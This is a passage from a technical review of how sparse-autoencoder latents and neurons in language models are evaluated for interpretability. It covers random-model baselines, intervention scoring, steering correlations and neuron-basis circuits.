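If high scores reflect what a model has learned, they should fall when the model has learned nothing. Thomas Heap and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They took 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

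| Version of the model | Weights | Vector for each token | Fuzzing result in Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained | well above chance |
| Random except for token vectors | random | trained | overlaps with trained |
| Fully random | random | random but fixed | overlaps with trained |
| Before training | Pythia's starting weights | random but fixed | overlaps with trained |
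| Control | trained | new random vector at every occurrence | near chance |

Trained weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. Random networks with a fixed vector for each token score about as well as the trained model, while the control, which keeps the trained weights, scores near chance. The main results are curves, so the exact size of any remaining gap is hard to read off.

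In the smaller models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one by its scores. The gap narrowed as the models grew. Changing the size of the SAEs or training them on ten times as much text did not change the overall pattern. Heap and colleagues tested only the Pythia family.

### How text alone produces coherent sentences

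Latents from random networks have tidy lists of top-activating examples. One latent in a fully random model responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another responds to "Christian" in "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". A third responds to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. The examples in each list share a token and little else, but a judge can still score well on such a latent if the explanation identifies the token.

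Random weights leave this pattern intact because most words are rare. Suppose a vector $x$ encodes which few of many possible properties are present, such as which token the model is reading:

$$x = Dz + \text{noise},$$

where $z$ is a long list that is mostly zeros and each column of $D$ is the direction for one property. If a layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is $(WD)z$ plus altered noise. The directions have changed, but $z$ hasn't, so an SAE can still recover it. Pythia-6.9B's SAEs have about 262,000 latents each, roughly five times the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, so there is room for every token to have its own latent.

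Real layers are also nonlinear, and in experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found that the outputs could be sparse even when the inputs were pure noise. Random networks may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve it, though they did not settle which effect matters more. They also cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Rare words in language often have specific meanings, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't match anything rare in the input.

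To separate single-token latents from more abstract ones, the researchers measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v .$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation, across its top-activating examples, that falls on token $v$. A latent that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.08. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but tended to stay low in random models.

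Entropy has to be read together with the score. The control had high entropy and low scores, because its latents responded to many tokens for no describable reason, and a polysemantic neuron could look the same. Random models produced high scores mostly at low entropy. The trained model also had latents with high entropy *and* high scores, and these are the best evidence in the study that an SAE found something the model had learned. (Even then, entropy isn't quite abstraction, since "trust", "Trust" and "TRUST" can count as three tokens.)

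### Two later checks

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeats the comparison on GPT-2 and again finds high detection scores for a random model. It proposes also training several SAEs that differ only in their random starting point and checking which latents reappear. The random model's latents scored well but didn't reappear across SAEs.

If latents simply track tokens, it is a little surprising that some don't reappear when an SAE is trained with a new random seed, because one would expect different SAEs to find the same tokens. Even if a latent does reappear, that doesn't prove the model uses it, since two SAEs trained on the same activations can share an artefact. But a latent that disappears with a new seed is a poor candidate for a basic part of the model, however clear its top-activating sentences are.

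A second check uses a trained model with a partly random dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted either the latents' directions or their activation patterns to random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. If guessing would score 0.71, as answering "none" does on SAEBench, the baselines achieve 84% of the trained SAEs' gain over guessing. This fits the older finding that the top sentences for random directions in BERT are as coherent as those for its coordinates.

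The baselines also nearly matched the trained SAEs on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and matched them on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). So even a test that changes the model's activations needs a random baseline.

### What a comparison has to subtract

Raw scores answer the question of which units are easier to describe. If the aim is to find out which units reveal more of what the model learned, each kind of unit needs its own baseline from a random model. With $L$ for the average score of latents and $N$ for that of neurons, the quantity to report is

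$$(L_{\text{trained}} - L_{\text{random}}) - (N_{\text{trained}} - N_{\text{random}}).$$

If latents averaged 0.80 on the trained model and 0.76 on the random one, while neurons averaged 0.65 and 0.58, latents would score 0.15 higher on the trained model. Subtracting the random model's scores would put latents 0.03 below neurons, because training raised the latents' score by only 0.04 and the neurons' by 0.07. Latents would still be easier to describe, but more of their score would come from the text.

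The latents' baseline has to come from a new SAE trained on the random model, which Ye and colleagues didn't include.

The subtraction has its own weaknesses. Scores can't exceed 1, so a unit with a high random baseline can score only slightly above it. Two models can also have the same average for different reasons, for example if one has latents for single tokens and the other has latents for topics. Comparing units of similar entropy would help with both problems.

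Even a large adjusted lead would not show whether the latents are parts of the model's computation or products of the decomposition. Korznikov and colleagues point out that ordinary language models have no reliable ground truth for checking this. They built their sparse language model to provide one, and an SAE trained on that model recovered its readable neurons poorly.

### Explaining a unit by what it does

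Top-activating sentences show when a unit is active, which may be a poor guide to what it does. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and an explanation of its inputs scored only 0.6 on detection. The latent is active wherever the next word is likely to concern reputation, so describing its inputs would require reproducing much of the model's computation up to that layer.

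They proposed *intervention scoring* for such cases. An explainer describes the effect of changing a latent. The researchers then have the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the latent changed. A scorer model reads each continuation and estimates how probable the explanation is. The score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{changed text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big],$$

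where $z$ is the explanation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts. If the explanation has a log-probability of −12 after the changed text and −15 after the normal text, that prompt contributes 3, meaning that the change made the explanation about 20 times as probable.

A strong enough change could make the model repeat a single word, which would be trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare changes of equal strength, measured by how much each one shifts the model's next-token probabilities. Latents from the trained SAE scored higher than those from a random SAE, especially under stronger changes. Real explanations also scored higher than randomly assigned ones.

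Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have higher intervention scores, but the correlation was only slightly negative, so a poor input explanation isn't a reliable sign of a clear effect. Still, discarding every latent with a low fuzzing score would remove many whose effects are easy to explain. The experiment covered one late layer, where latents affecting the next word may be especially common, and it didn't include neurons. Neurons also write in a fixed direction, so intervention scoring might be as useful for them as for latents.

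Part of a latent's effect is visible in its weights. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns vectors into next-token scores to see which tokens the latent promotes. They counted a latent as semantic if its leading tokens formed a tight group, such as "frozen", "freezer" and "ice". About a quarter of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B met this criterion, although the share depends on the thresholds.

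In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the first layers passed this output test, but over half of those in the last did. Matching the encoder's weights with the vectors of *input* tokens gave the opposite trend. Early latents mostly recognise tokens and late ones mostly predict them, so top-activating sentences probably describe an early latent's role better than a late one's.

Liu and Deng then switched off semantic latents one at a time and measured the effect on the token each was most associated with. The semantic latent had a larger effect than a comparison latent active at the same position in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change in the token's score was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic latents, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison latents.

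A latent can also affect attention in the next layer by changing what its position attends to or how strongly later positions attend to that position. Neither effect has to involve a recognisable group of tokens, and a list of top-activating sentences doesn't show either one.

Two latents can even have different sentences and nearly the same effect. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a pair from an SAE for Pythia-160M. One is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "their" and "whose", so a judge who saw only the sentences would report two clear and unrelated units. In a sample, they were active at 316 and 57 positions and overlapped at only 7. But when the researchers added each latent's direction to the model on 18 prompts where both were normally inactive, both raised the score of the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their effects on the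 output had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

### Do readable dictionaries steer better?

Latents can be used for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the residual stream so that the model writes about a chosen concept. Wang and colleagues tested whether more interpretable SAEs steer models better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and measured interpretability with SAEBench. A judge rated the steered model's answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a 0 on any of them made the score 0.

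Kendall's tau between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, 0 when agreements and disagreements balance, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.298 means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

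The relation varied with the number of latents active per token. Each row of the table covers 15 SAEs. The last column is the share of random 21-token windows in which a latent would be active if all 16,384 latents fired equally often.

| Latents active per token | Kendall's tau | Random windows with the latent active |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 6% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 10% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 19% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 34% |
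| 520 | −0.22 | 49% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 66% |

Only the value for 50 active latents is statistically significant at the 5% level. The average over the six rows is 0.165, and its interval includes zero. Among SAEs of equal sparsity, scores on the two tests may therefore have little or no relation, and some of the overall correlation could arise because sparser SAEs do better on both.

Flaws in the interpretability score may also hide a real relation with steering. On SAEBench, correct explanations lose points when many random windows activate the latent, as they would at the dense end of the table. Noise in the steering scores would also weaken the correlation, since only five instructions per concept counted towards the final result.

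Many latents barely affect the output, so Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on latents chosen for their effect. They amplified each latent and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Choosing the latents with the largest change improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method. With these latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. The selection itself may explain part of that drop, because latents that all steer well vary less in how well they steer.

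The study compares SAEs with one another, so it doesn't test whether latents steer better than neurons. Its result is evidence against choosing an SAE for steering based only on its interpretability score.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs with other ways of reading and changing a model's internal vectors. For simple concepts, SAEs did worse than the logit lens, which uses the model's own output matrix to translate an internal vector into scores for tokens. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this partly to wrong labels on latents. If a latent is labelled "Paris" but actually affects something else, steering towards Paris fails because the label is wrong. When they also counted the coherence of the text, plain prompting did better than any of these methods.

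### The latents that matter most

Comparisons usually average over a random sample, so a latent that produces 5% of all activation counts as much as one that is almost never active. In the Gemma 3 4B transcoder described earlier, 9% of the latents produced 64% of the activations. A random sample of 200 latents would contain about 18 of these highly active ones.

Zhang and Wang examined whether the most active latents are as clear as the rest. They define the dominance of latent $i$ at a token as its share of the total activation,

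$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|},$$

and sort latents into quarters by their average share. For each latent, a judge reads the explanation and three excerpts with low, medium and high activation, then ranks them. The score is the share of rankings that are completely right, and guessing would give 17%. This test is stricter than asking whether a latent is active. For 80 artificial latents, it always preferred a correct explanation to one that swapped the strong and medium activations, whereas yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

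Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained among latents that were active about equally often, but it is small and appeared in only 65% of the SAEs. It was largest in BatchTopK, a common design, where the dominant latents averaged 61.5% and the rest 67.4%. In Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, the dominant latents did slightly better, though not significantly.

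How much this distorts an average depends on the weights. If the dominant quarter produced 80% of all activation, the overall score would be 62.3% when weighted by activation and 63.5% from a random sample. For BatchTopK, the two scores would be 62.7% and 65.9%. A random sample therefore makes an SAE look somewhat clearer than its most active part, but on this evidence weighting by activation would lower the score by a few points at most. Zhang and Wang didn't score neurons, so the effect on the gap between neurons and latents is unknown.

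Dominance measures a share of activation, which can differ from importance because a large activation may have little effect on later layers. It also uses $f_i$ without accounting for the length of the decoder direction, so when decoder directions differ in length, it depends partly on each latent's arbitrary scale. Switching latents off and measuring the change in the model's output would give more meaningful weights but take much more compute.

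### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for one behaviour of a model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons can be as small as circuits built from latents. If latents were the better units, one would expect their circuits to be smaller.

They used sentences in which the verb has to agree with the subject, such as "The parents", which "are" can follow and "is" can't. The behaviour to explain, $m$, is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and calculated

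$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. If the whole model gives a difference of 4, the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the empty circuit gives 0, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's units to their averages, which should remove the behaviour.

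Earlier circuit studies had used the feed-forward block's output to represent neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden layer, before the projection back to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Latents still had a slight advantage, which disappeared when they used a better method of estimating each unit's contribution. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were then enough for almost perfect results.

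This removes one argument for latents, at least for these tasks. Neurons also reproduce the block's output exactly, whereas an SAE leaves an error that the circuit may have to include as an unexplained part. But the main evidence comes from four simple sentence patterns, with 40 test pairs each. Latents could do better on behaviours that draw on more varied knowledge.

A small circuit may also be hard to read. If its neurons were no clearer than the random ones in Ye and colleagues' blind rating, a person would find a pattern in about 56 of the 200. The researchers themselves say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Choosing between the two kinds of unit requires weighing how many units a circuit needs against how well each can be described, and a sentence-based score measures only the second.

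### Why researchers still use the scores

Top-activating sentences are cheap to collect and explain. Paulo and colleagues estimated that explaining a million latents with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $200. At their prices, explaining all 131,000 latents in one layer would cost about $26, and testing each explanation by detection on 100 excerpts about $770. Intervention scoring, by contrast, requires generating new text for every latent and prompt. The cheap scores agree moderately well with human ratings, and the near-chance result for Heap and colleagues' control shows that a low score can indicate that there is no pattern to describe.

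Descriptions are useful for deciding what to test next. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons that contributed to the answer, "Austin". Earlier work had already described each neuron by having a model write 20 candidate descriptions and keeping the one with the highest simulation score.

The researchers read these descriptions and hand-picked 23 neurons, which fell into six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. The experiment doesn't show what the other 234 neurons contribute.

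One neuron in the "say a capital" group had the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Changing this neuron's activation alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. The description covered only the text on which the neuron is active, but it was enough to choose the neuron for the experiment that revealed this effect.
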